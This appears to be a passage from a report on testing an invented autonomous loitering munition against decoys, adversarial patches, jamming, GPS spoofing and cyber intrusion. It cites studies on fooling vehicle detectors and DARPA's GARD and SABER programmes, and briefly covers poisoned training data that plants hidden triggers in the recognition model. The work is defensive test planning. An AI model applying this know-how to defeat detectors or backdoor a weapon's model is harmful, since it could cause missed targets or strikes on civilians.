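An enemy may want the munition to miss its target or to strike something else. To test for misses, the red team hides or disguises a real target in every search, and the testers count how often the munition still finds it. This test relates to requirement 4, that the munition succeed in at least 60 per cent of searches despite the enemy's countermeasures. To test for wrong strikes, which relate to requirement 2, the testers need many searches with no target, in which the red team tries to make the munition attack other objects.

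One perfect decoy for each real vehicle is enough to make the munition fail requirement 4. If the munition cannot tell the two apart and attacks whichever it meets first, it will hit the real one only half the time. With four decoys for each vehicle, it would have to reject about three decoys in every four to hit the real one 60 per cent of the time, even if it never overlooked the real vehicle.

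The requirements also treat an attack on a decoy as equivalent to an attack on a bus, which few commanders would do. Requirement 2 allows an attack on anything other than the target type in only 1 search in 1,000, and requirement 4 keeps that limit when the enemy uses decoys. Read literally, these requirements fail a munition that attacks a plywood copy of the target in an empty field twice in 1,000 searches. The plan should count attacks on decoys in the open as wasted munitions, and count separately attacks on decoys near people and on real civilian or friendly vehicles that the enemy has made to resemble the target.

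Testers have to run the decoy and camouflage tests on the same version of the software, because fixing one weakness can worsen the other. For example, if developers raise the score that an object must reach before the munition attacks it, the share of decoys attacked might fall from 40 to 10 per cent, but the share of netted targets found might also fall, from 70 to 45 per cent. A programme that tested the old version against nets and the new one against decoys could report that the munition finds 70 per cent of netted targets and attacks only 10 per cent of decoys, although neither version can do both.

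### Designing the test

Planners start with what the enemy is likely to know and what it can afford. For the munition, they might set up three levels of knowledge:

| What the enemy has | What the red team receives | How it can attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of earlier strikes | Films of the munition in action | Try nets, decoys and new behaviour, and see what works |
| Vehicle-recognition software like the munition's | A publicly available model | Design patterns against that model and hope they also work on the munition |
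| An unexploded munition | The munition's own camera and model | Calculate patterns against the model itself |

Researchers call the last level white-box access and the first black-box access. White-box tests may exaggerate the danger from an enemy who has never captured the weapon. But enemies do recover munitions that fail to explode, so testers who leave out white-box tests are assuming that the enemy will not recover one or could not extract its software.

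The limits on the red team's resources should be just as specific. The team might get six people, three weeks, materials from a builders' merchant, 2,000 dollars for each vehicle and half an hour to put everything in place. The setup limit matters because a pattern that takes two days to apply is of little use to a unit that moves every few hours.

The red team then works in rounds. It tries several methods, the developers change the software to counter the ones that worked, and the red team studies the new version and tries again. If the testers stop after the developers' changes, they have measured the defence only against attacks the developers already knew about.

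When testers pick the attack that succeeded most often, the results that led them to pick it tend to overstate how well it works. Suppose the red team tries 12 methods ten times each, and every method has a 50 per cent chance of working on each try. There is about a 49 per cent chance that at least one method will succeed eight times or more. Testers should therefore repeat the most successful method in new trials and use only those trials to estimate its success rate.

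Testers should also report the results for each method separately. If the munition succeeds in 85 per cent of searches against nets, 80 per cent against decoys and 30 per cent against the two together, its average is 65 per cent, which appears to meet requirement 4. But an enemy who can afford both will use them together, and the munition will then succeed in only 30 per cent of searches. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the munition's success rate against a given method exceeds 60 per cent, testers need at least 23 successes in 30 trials.

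#### Measuring success

Two measures are common. Accuracy under attack is the share of all cases that the weapon gets right while the enemy interferes. Attack success rate is the share of the cases the weapon gets right without interference that it gets wrong under attack. Suppose the munition finds its target in 90 of 100 searches normally, and in 36 when the searches are repeated with a patterned net over the vehicle. Its accuracy under attack is 36 per cent. If all 36 successes are among the original 90, the net caused 54 of those 90 searches to fail, and the attack success rate is 60 per cent.

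Testers also need a control, in this case a plain net of the same size. If the munition's successes fall from 90 to 50 with the plain net and to 36 with the patterned one, the pattern accounts for only 14 of the 54 lost targets. Many published figures lack this comparison. Shrestha and colleagues added their designs to simulated aerial pictures and tested them against four detectors, which draw boxes around the vehicles they find. The designs caused the detectors to miss between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent of vehicles, but Shrestha and colleagues attribute between half and nine-tenths of that effect to the mere presence of an object on the roof.

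Testers should report results by range, angle and light, because one overall figure can hide large differences. In the same study's simulated images, a two-metre decal worked against one model 28.9 per cent of the time when the camera looked almost straight down, and never when it looked from more than 60 degrees off vertical. Height mattered even more. With the camera almost overhead, the decal worked 69.1 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres, but only 3.6 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Time of day made much less difference.

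A decal like this would probably have no effect while the munition searches from a few hundred metres up. At 50 metres per second, a dive covers the last 30 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a pattern that works only within that range might take effect too late to save the vehicle, though it could still disturb the final steering. Testers would have to fly the whole approach to find out.

### Printed patterns on real vehicles

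Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, under three kinds of light. They detected no effect. With so few photographs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, which is above the 12.1 per cent predicted by the simulation. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the simulation. It also used model vehicles on a table, so its results may not hold on a battlefield.

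Larger experiments are more worrying. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) includes a table, credited to earlier work, of results for three full-size cars filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and about 60 metres above a car park. Printed patterns on or around the cars reduced the detector's confidence to between about 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. The effect on a weapon depends on its detection threshold. If the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and the software ignores anything below 0.5, a fall to 75 per cent leaves the car detectable at 0.68, while a fall to 20 per cent hides it at 0.18. The films contain more than 7,000 frames, but they show only three cars in two places, so they provide much less evidence than 7,000 independent tests would.

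The most effective attack also differed between simulation and physical tests. In simulation, strips of pattern on the ground around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a pattern on the roof. Outdoors, the roof pattern was generally stronger, so a red team that relied on simulation alone would have chosen the weaker attack. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint make the strips less effective, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car.

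Woo and Lee's digital tests included random patterns as a control. The detector's mean average precision, a standard score that penalises both missed vehicles and false reports, was 56 per cent on untouched pictures. It fell to 20 per cent with a random pattern on the roof and to 6 per cent with a calculated one, so the random pattern alone produced almost three-quarters of the drop. Woo and Lee conclude that the calculated patterns were mainly responsible for the drop. Their confidence measure supports this better than the precision score does, since the calculated roof pattern cut confidence by 73 per cent and the random one by 29 per cent.

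Other physical tests had mixed results. Shrestha and colleagues report that Du and colleagues put patterns on and near real cars and found that the attack also worked outside the computer. Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patterns against overhead detection and concluded that the attack was substantially harder under those conditions and that the real threat might be lower than earlier work had implied.

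This is difficult partly because a printed pattern has to work on many vehicles from many viewpoints. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated pictures, every pattern succeeded, but a single printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures. The lower figure is the better guide to how well a pattern would work in practice, because an enemy cannot know exactly which picture the munition's camera will take.

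### Why published defences failed

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers have broken most of the prominent ones. Talluri (2026) traces this history in *AUTO-ART*. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a simple one-step calculation was enough to deceive a neural network. Defensive distillation appeared to stop such attacks until Carlini and Wagner defeated it with a more careful search. Athalye and colleagues then broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018.

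Many of these defences had blocked the attacker's usual search method without removing the weakness. An attacker who has the model follows its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture most increases the error. Some defences, often unintentionally, make the gradient flat, random or misleading. The usual search then fails, so the defence appears to work. Pictures that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them another way, for instance by calculating the gradient on a similar model without the defence.

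Shrestha and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion of this kind themselves. Their attack on one model succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, no better than an ordinary decal, which might have suggested that the model's design made it immune. They then found and fixed a fault in the search, and the success rate against the same model rose to 5.9 per cent.

In 2020 Croce and Hein tried to make tests of image-recognition defences depend less on the attacker's skill. They combined four attacks into a standard package, AutoAttack, that needs no adjustment, and used it to retest more than 50 models. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. A fixed package is a useful minimum test, but it cannot adapt to a new defence. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues showed that defences which use an image generator to clean each picture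 before recognition also fail once the attacker computes the gradient correctly and allows for the generator's randomness.

One effective defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers. This mainly improves resistance to the kinds of attack used in training. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models that uses a fixed set of attacks, is still a standard reference. A common test lets an attacker change each colour value in a tiny photograph by at most 8 steps out of 255. Such changes are hard to see and very different from a net over a vehicle.

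Models that do well on one kind of change often do badly on others. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models in 2023 against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the kind of attack, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case performance on leading models. He is an independent researcher presenting his own testing software, and his review draws on nine sources, so the size of the gap needs confirmation, though its existence is much better established.

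Adapting an attack to a new defence has so far taken expert labour, but AI agents may reduce the amount needed. In a 2025 study by Carlini and colleagues, the best agent broke 75 per cent of defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of those in researchers' real code. Agents have improved considerably since, so testers should not assume that only a well-funded enemy can adapt its attacks.

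Defence programmes also lack an open benchmark of their own. Sofia and colleagues want adversarial testing to begin in 2026–2027 and an open robustness benchmark for military systems to follow in 2027–2029.

### A mathematical guarantee and what it leaves out

Some defences come with a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the model on each one and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

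Let *pA* be the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the most common label, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. The final answer cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the radius *R*:

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

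Altering the picture by a distance *r* moves all of its noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the leading label's position on the bell curve by *r*/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two positions meet when 2*r*/σ equals the original gap between them, and solving for *r* gives the formula for *R*.

A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so an alteration within that radius, if spread evenly, can change each value by only 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step out of 255. More noise makes the radius larger if the model's answers stay equally consistent, but it also hides small or distant vehicles. The method is also slow, because the software can only estimate *pA* and *pB* by running the model many times. With 1,000 copies of each picture and 30 pictures a second, the munition would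 need to run the model 30,000 times a second, which is probably too many for a small processor.

The guarantee does not cover a plywood decoy. Suppose the decoy fills an area of 40 by 20 pixels where the camera would otherwise have seen grass, and changes the 2,400 colour values there by a typical 0.3. The total change is then 14.7, about 23 times the radius. The proof covers only small changes to a given picture, and does not show that the original answer was right. If the model labels 99 per cent of the noisy pictures of the decoy "target" and 1 per cent "lorry", the radius rises to 1.16, so smoothing would protect the wrong answer against larger changes than it protected the right one in the earlier example.

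### What GARD and SABER set out to do

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to move beyond defences that worked only against particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, researchers were to develop the theory of why models are vulnerable, build defences against broad categories of attack and measure them in realistic scenarios. The programme published several tools:

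- Armory, a virtual test platform for repeatable trials of defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library with which developers can attack and defend their own models.
- APRICOT, a set of images for studying how well physical patterns work against object detectors.
- A set of "test dummies", sample defences built on common ideas, for researchers who want to learn how to evaluate them.

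These tools make testing cheaper and easier to repeat. In Armory, researchers can test their defences against known attacks and alter the scenarios (DARPA, 2021). A programme that ran only existing attacks would miss one designed for its particular weapon. In March 2024, DefenseScoop reported that DARPA had passed defensive capabilities from GARD to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office (*DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*).

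A second programme, SABER, concentrates on attacking complete systems in the field. In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA argues that earlier experiments usually gave attackers perfect control over the input and full access to the model. The results of those experiments are therefore an upper limit that attacks may not reach in practice.

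SABER plans two exercises over 24 months, each with four week-long experiments over nine months. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make autonomous drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The red team receives no passwords, copy of the model or backdoor. It has to cope with glare, weather and viewing angle, and it may combine physical tricks with cyber-attacks and electronic warfare. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that testers have been "overly focused on the model" when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

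DARPA scores the red team with a formula that combines damage, time and cost:

ARTE = 1 / (θP × *P* + θT × *T* + θC × *C*)

ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θ values are weights that sum to 1. The target is a score 40 per cent higher than in the first experiment by the ninth month. If the weights are equal and *P* = 0.5, *T* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.3, the score is 2.5. Cutting *T* to 0.1 raises the score to 3.3, an increase of a third, although the attack does no more damage. Speed and cost matter in war, but a weapon's testers would need to see *P* on its own.

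DARPA has publicly described SABER's aims and methods but has released no results. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown".

### Do subtle patterns matter when crude decoys work?

Sceptics can point out that an enemy can deceive a camera without mathematics. Building a plywood vehicle requires no knowledge of the munition's software, and the decoy works from many angles and may also deceive the crew watching the screen. It will probably keep working after developers retrain the model, whereas a pattern calculated against one version may fail against the next. The decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed varied widely in effectiveness even between existing models. Against one model that labels every pixel, their success rate was 60 percentage points above the control, but against the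 four detectors the difference was never more than 2.6 points.

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) finds that unrestricted calculated patterns are highly effective at hiding vehicles from overhead detection, but that patterns designed to be easier to apply work less well. Changing the vehicle's shape as well as its surface restored most of the lost effectiveness, which suggests that crude and calculated methods may work best together.

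Subtle attacks are worth taking seriously mostly because an enemy could use them at scale. Every munition carries the same software, so one successful pattern could protect a whole fleet for the cost of printing it. A pattern might also make the munition attack an object that looks nothing like an air-defence vehicle to a person. A crew with a working link could recognise the mistake and abort, but not if the enemy had also jammed the link.

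SABER could provide some of the missing evidence. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, and later ones add new techniques. If the later attacks degrade the vehicles and drones no further than the first, the sceptics will have a stronger case. Bastian's (2025) slides for prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, use a decoy and camouflage to illustrate physical attacks on an infrared target-recognition system, so the programme also considers crude methods.

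On present evidence, the munition's testers should spend most of their flights on nets, decoys and unusual behaviour. They can search for patterns calculated to fool image recognition on a computer, where they can easily try thousands, and then print and flight-test only those that clearly outperform a plain panel of the same size. They should also flight-test any pattern that draws an attack onto a bus or a friendly vehicle, even if it works only occasionally, because an enemy could print it again.

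## Jamming, false navigation signals and lost links

An enemy can attack the munition's radio as well as use decoys and camouflage against its camera. The invented munition receives commands from its crew, including the order to abort, and sends its camera picture back to them. It gets its position from satellite navigation such as GPS and receives reports from other systems, such as the latest positions of friendly units.

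If an enemy jams the command link, nobody can abort a wrong attack. Without satellite navigation signals, the munition's estimate of its position drifts, and without incoming reports it works from old information. A false navigation signal can lead the munition outside its assigned area, and a false report can put a friendly unit in the wrong place on the munition's map. False commands could let an outsider take over the munition, which is a problem of unauthorised access.

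Links also fail without enemy action. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite service for Russian users in Ukraine. This reduced Russia's ability to strike Ukrainian supply routes at longer range, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that an army's own jammers can also bring down its networks.

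### The jamming-to-signal ratio

The jamming-to-signal ratio, *J*/*S*, is the power of the jamming at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal there. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so for the command link:

*J*/*S* = (*P*J / *P*S) × (*d*S / *d*J)²

*P*J and *P*S are the powers that the jammer and the controller radiate, and *d*J and *d*S are their distances from the munition. If both radiate the same power, a jammer 5 km away has an advantage of (20/5)², or 16, over a controller 20 km away, so the controller would need 16 times as much power to match it. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), ten times its base-10 logarithm, which makes this advantage 12 dB.

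A jammer parked beside the target gains a greater advantage over the controller as the munition approaches. When the munition is 1 km from the jammer and 24 km from the controller, the advantage is almost 28 dB. Russia has fitted jammers to some of its Shahed-type attack drones to disrupt the interceptors that chase them, so the jammer travels with the target. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* quotes an American analyst who considers the early results mixed.

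How much jamming a link can withstand depends on the receiver. Suppose the controller hops among 100 channels in an order the enemy doesn't know. A jammer that covers them all puts only a hundredth of its power into each, a loss of 20 dB. If its signal would have been 12 dB stronger than the controller's on a single channel, it is now 8 dB weaker.

Satellite positioning is much easier to jam because GPS satellites are about 20,000 km away. With a clear path, the signal from a one-watt jammer 5 km away arrives more than 60,000 times (about 48 dB) stronger than the ordinary civilian GPS signal.

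To block the munition's video, an enemy must jam the crew's receiver rather than the munition's. If the jammer is 15 km from the crew, the munition is 20 km away and both transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal reaches the crew only 2.5 dB stronger. But video carries far more data than an abort command and usually tolerates less interference. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes video as an acute vulnerability for both sides in Ukraine, although jamming of the control link has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones. Testers should jam the two directions separately as well as together, because a crew can stop a wrong attack only if the video reaches them and their command reaches the munition.

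### Finding the level at which behaviour changes

A trial with the jammer either off or at full power shows little about what happens in between. Testers should raise the ratio in small steps until the munition's behaviour changes, and record what it does at each step. For the command link, the results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Jamming-to-signal ratio | What happens |
|---|---|
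| Below 10 dB | The link works normally |
| 10 to 16 dB | Abort commands arrive up to 1 second late |
| 16 to 21 dB | Some abort commands arrive 9 seconds late, but the crew's screen still shows a good link |
| Above 21 dB | The munition registers the link as lost after 3 seconds and starts its lost-link routine |

The range from 16 to 21 dB is the most dangerous. The crew think they can stop the munition, but some commands will arrive too late to meet the 5-second limit in requirement 6. Above 21 dB, they at least know they have lost control.

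Testers should then lower the ratio again, because a receiver may need a much better signal to recover a link than to keep one. If the munition recovers the link only below 14 dB, lowering the ratio from 22 to 17 dB will not reconnect it. Testers should also restore the link while the munition is diving, to see whether it obeys an abort command that the crew sent several seconds earlier.

*Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a binding set of US Department of Defense rules, requires test organisations to report the jamming-to-signal ratio and how long a given kind of jamming takes to do harm. They must also report how long the system takes to switch on the right protection and how well that protection works against a wide variety of attacks. Test plans must cover both recovery and how the system operates among many ordinary transmitters, which can interfere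 with a weapon unintentionally.

### Why the area limit depends on navigation

The munition can measure its 40 minutes without any outside signal, so testers can check the time limit with every radio switched off. The area limit is harder to check because it is only as accurate as the munition's estimate of its own position.

When satellite positioning fails, the munition can fall back on inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure its acceleration, and its software adds up the readings to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get position. A small constant error in the readings, called a bias, therefore grows quickly:

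error = ½ × bias × time²

An uncorrected bias of one thousandth of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, causes a position error of about 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten. The error passes 50 metres, the whole margin in requirement 3, after 101 seconds. If the software misjudges which way is down by 0.06 degrees, the effect is the same, because it mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration.

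On longer flights the formula overstates the error, because gravity partly corrects it as the munition moves around the curve of the Earth. But the same bias would still produce an error of about 13 km by minute 40, which is more than the width of the munition's box.

A range can test how well a munition navigates without satellite positioning by cutting off the signal at different points in the search and tracking the munition independently by radar. Testers should use several munitions, each at high and low temperatures, because every sensor has its own bias, which changes with temperature. Twenty flights with one good munition would show little about the others produced.

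The munition's software can also estimate its own uncertainty and keep further from the edge as that uncertainty grows. Testers then have to check the estimate against radar. If the software estimates with 95 per cent confidence that its position is correct to within 100 metres, the radar should show a larger error in no more than about one case in 20.

#### False positions

A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, whereas a spoofed one may report a wrong position as valid. The munition can detect a sudden jump by comparing the satellite position with its accelerometer readings, but a slow change may look like ordinary drift. Testers should vary how quickly the false position moves away from the true one, and record the largest error the munition accepts before it rejects the signal.

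Whether jamming or false signals are the greater threat depends on the receiver. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russia now gives its satellite receivers more resistant antennas, which make simple noise jamming largely ineffective and push its opponents towards false signals. Against the control links of small Ukrainian drones, however, Russian forces seem far better at noise jamming than at systematic spoofing, according to GIS Reports. A test plan based on only one of these cases could miss the threat in the other.

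### Remedies and their weak points

Antennas with several elements can reduce reception from the direction of a jammer. In general, an antenna with four elements can suppress three jammers in different directions, so testers should test it against four. They should also bank the munition sharply, since a turn may point the antenna towards the jammer.

Terrain matching lets a drone navigate by camera instead of by satellite signals. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes the method, citing Ukraine's defence ministry. The drone's computer compares the roads, rivers and contours below with satellite images that the crew loaded before launch to work out its position. The enemy can't jam this by radio, but fog, smoke, darkness and snow can hide the ground. Shelling can make the images out of date, and large fields or stretches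 of water may have no features to match.

A wrong match can be worse than none because the munition treats a false position as certain. Suppose 98 per cent of matches are within 10 metres, but 2 per cent put the munition in a similar field 400 metres away. The average error is less than 18 metres, well within a 50-metre margin, yet one match in 50 could send the munition far outside its box. Testers should therefore report how often large errors occur. They should also fly with images from another season and over ground that has changed since the satellite photographed it.

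Some drones avoid radio links by trailing an optical fibre back to the operator, a method that emerged in Ukraine in 2024. Jamming can't affect the fibre, but the fibre can snag or break, and the drone has to carry its weight. This method suits a flight to one place better than 40 minutes of circling. For weapons that still need radio, Sofia and colleagues propose pilot projects for jamming-resistant communications in 2026–2027.

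### What the weapon does when the link is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what the munition will do when it can no longer reach its crew. Each option needs its own tests:

| Lost-link action | Main danger | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Continue searching and attack | Nobody can abort | Fly whole searches with the link off from launch, and count wrong attacks |
| Loiter until the link returns | A jammer can keep it circling until its time runs out | Cut the link for seconds and for minutes, and check that the 40-minute clock keeps running |
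| Return to a set place | It may carry a live warhead over friendly troops | Combine a lost link with a false position, and check that the warhead is safe |
| Self-destruct | It may explode or fall on people | Trigger the routine with an inert warhead at many points in the search, and map where the parts land |

An enemy who learns what a munition does when it loses its link can exploit that response. If the munition returns home, one jammer can send every munition back, and false navigation signals could bring them down somewhere else. If it self-destructs, the enemy can jam the link while the munition is over a village. Red teams should therefore know the lost-link response and choose when to cut the link.

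The lost-link routine also affects how officials classify the weapon. In 2012 the US Department of Defense prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting their own targets after losing communications. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 directive omits this rule. But a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous, so a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact with its pilot would too.

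#### Recall against resistance to jamming

The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. For a munition in flight, this usually requires a working link, but if the munition needs a link to attack, an enemy can prevent the attack by jamming the link.

Suppose the invented munition attacks its target in 80 per cent of searches and starts a wrong attack in 1 search in 200. The crew abort 95 per cent of wrong attacks when the link works, and jamming leaves it working in 60 per cent of searches. If the munition may attack only with a working link, it succeeds in 48 per cent of searches, below the 60 per cent in requirement 4. If it may also attack without one, it succeeds in 80 per cent but carries out a wrong attack in about 1 search in 465, more than twice the rate that requirement 2 allows.

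Neither setting passes. One compromise lets the munition attack for a limited time after its last contact, perhaps five minutes. This gives commanders some chance to recall it and makes brief jamming useless, but an enemy who can jam for longer than five minutes can still stop the attack. A munition intended to fight without a link therefore has to meet requirement 2 without help from its crew.

### Evidence from Ukraine

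Jamming can make a weapon ineffective even if it worked well when it arrived. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, fell from 70 to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from an interview, not from published firing data. Even so, accuracy measured before the jamming would have been a poor guide to performance that summer.

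One response has been to let drones guide themselves over the last stretch of their flight, where hills and jammers most often cut the link. A Ukrainian deputy minister told Janes that operators typically choose the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work. The drone then follows the target by itself. According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukraine adopted this guidance on a large scale for FPV drones (small attack drones that a pilot flies using a video feed) in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

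The most cited figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which estimates that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful engagements from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The software also makes up for unskilled pilots, so part of the gain may be unrelated to jamming. CSIS adds that the drones' precision is "not very high", which matters more on a street with buses than against a lone vehicle.

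In April 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, tested new FPV drones from eight manufacturers under several types of jamming. The drones flew up to 25 km, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* claims success in the full set of tests only for "certain solutions". The ministry uses a different test method for each class of drone, according to the Ukrainian news report *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (LB.ua, 2026). The ministry gave no jamming-to-signal ratios, so outsiders can't tell how hard the tests were.

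A trial in September 2026 focused on guidance. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that six of the seven passed and were recommended for procurement. It does not mention jamming, decoys or civilian traffic.

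Requiring two hits in three attempts is a lenient standard. A drone that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time has a 78 per cent chance. The trial could not show how often the drones would strike the wrong vehicle, though it may be a sensible way to choose cheap drones quickly in wartime.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also says in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It does not say how many drones Ukraine launched, so the increase may reflect wider use more than better guidance.

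The ministry says a person still decides on each strike, so most of this evidence concerns the last few hundred metres of an attack on a target a person has chosen. That is a much easier task than searching alone for 40 minutes. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* cites an expert who said that an error during a 200 km flight without an operator could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

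Tests for wrong strikes should cover even the last stretch of the flight. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that basic guidance modules follow a patch of contrast in the picture, while more advanced ones recognise types of object. Testers could drive a lorry across the line of sight after the drone has locked on, and see whether the drone stays with its original target. They should repeat this on every type of drone that will carry the module, because makers tune each module to a particular airframe.

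### Jamming at test ranges

Jamming strong enough to test a weapon can also disrupt civilian aircraft, phones and emergency services. US law forbids deliberate interference with authorised radio signals, so a test range must get its frequencies, power and times approved before jamming outdoors. The US Department of Defense cites GPS jamming near airliners as an example of how public safety limits testing and training. With a clear path, the signal from a one-watt jammer would be about 22 dB stronger than the GPS signal at an airliner 100 km away, although the aircraft's antenna would receive less of the jamming signal because it faces the sky.

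Secrecy also limits these tests. If a test range transmits signals intended for use in war, foreign receivers may record them, and the enemy can then prepare for them.

Testers can avoid both problems in an anechoic chamber, a room with metal walls that keep radio waves in and foam that absorbs reflections. They hang the munition inside, simulate the satellite signals and add jamming from several directions. Because the ratio of jamming power to signal power matters more than the absolute power, they can run all the tests at low power.

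A munition hanging in a test chamber doesn't move, so its accelerometer readings don't match the simulated flight. The simulator has to replace those readings, which leaves the accelerometers' real drift untested. The chamber also lacks the hills that block signals and the ground that reflects them. Testers can save more money by feeding signals to the receiver through a cable, but this bypasses the antenna and any protection it provides.

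Testers can do much of the remaining work in flight without transmitting any jamming. They can program the munition to ignore its satellite receiver or command link at a chosen moment, then measure its drift and observe the lost-link routine. This doesn't show whether the munition would detect real jamming, so they still need a few live flights on a remote range, at jamming-to-signal ratios close to those that changed its behaviour in the chamber. If the link failed at 21 dB in the chamber but fails at 13 dB in the air, the chamber tests have missed something, such as interference from the munition's own motor.

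## Unauthorised access and control

Someone who gains access to an autonomous weapon's software, electronics or data can change what it does, and the crew might not notice until it attacks the wrong target. Jamming, by contrast, disrupts the signals that reach the weapon but leaves the weapon unchanged.

### Who might interfere, and where

People handle a weapon's code and parts for years before it flies, and an enemy may pick it up afterwards. For the munition, testers would have to consider at least these routes:

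| Route | What an intruder could do | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Command link | Send a false order or a new search box | Send forged commands and repeat old genuine ones |
| Maintenance equipment | Alter every munition that one laptop services | Connect a laptop that the red team controls |
| Software updates | Insert code before the builder approves the update | Try to break into the builder's systems |
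| Training data | Teach the recognition model a hidden response | Trace the pictures and search the model for triggers |
| Supplied components | Hide a function in a chip or a software library | Trace the parts and take samples apart |
| Captured munition | Extract the model and secret keys | Give specialists intact munitions and a deadline |
| Insider | Misuse legitimate access | Give the red team a real user's account and see whether anyone notices |
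| Vendor | Disable or change the model from a distance | Try to do so with the vendor's own access |

Some of these routes affect far more munitions than others. A forged command might redirect one, whereas a poisoned model would affect every munition that carries it. Keeping a munition off the internet gives only limited protection, because the laptop used to maintain it may have been online.

An intruder may also combine weaknesses. A stolen password might give access to the laptop, and a flaw in the munition's software might then let the intruder use the laptop to install unapproved code on the munition. Neither weakness would be enough alone, so testers who examined them separately could rate both as minor.

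### From a map of entry points to a red-team attack

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since 25 February 2026, sets the rules for cyber tests during development. It covers all the department's systems, including early prototypes. For later tests with trained operators, planners use the US Department of Defense's 2024 manual, which also sets rules for jamming.

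Testers begin by mapping the attack surface, which is every point where someone could gain access to the system. The Department of War requires a working group to examine communications, software, hardware, suppliers and human contact, and to diagram the result. The group also uses a bill of materials, which lists the product's parts and software libraries. If researchers later discover a flaw in a library, the group can check the list to see whether the munition contains that library.

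The group then holds a mission-based cyber risk assessment, a kind of war game in which some participants plan attacks while operators, defenders and engineers work out what each attack would do to the mission. For the munition, they might find that an intruder who reads the mission files learns where the helicopters will cross, while one who changes the files can send the munition to a village. The department wants the results to guide later tests without limiting them, since an enemy may attack in a way the participants did not foresee.

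#### Cooperative tests

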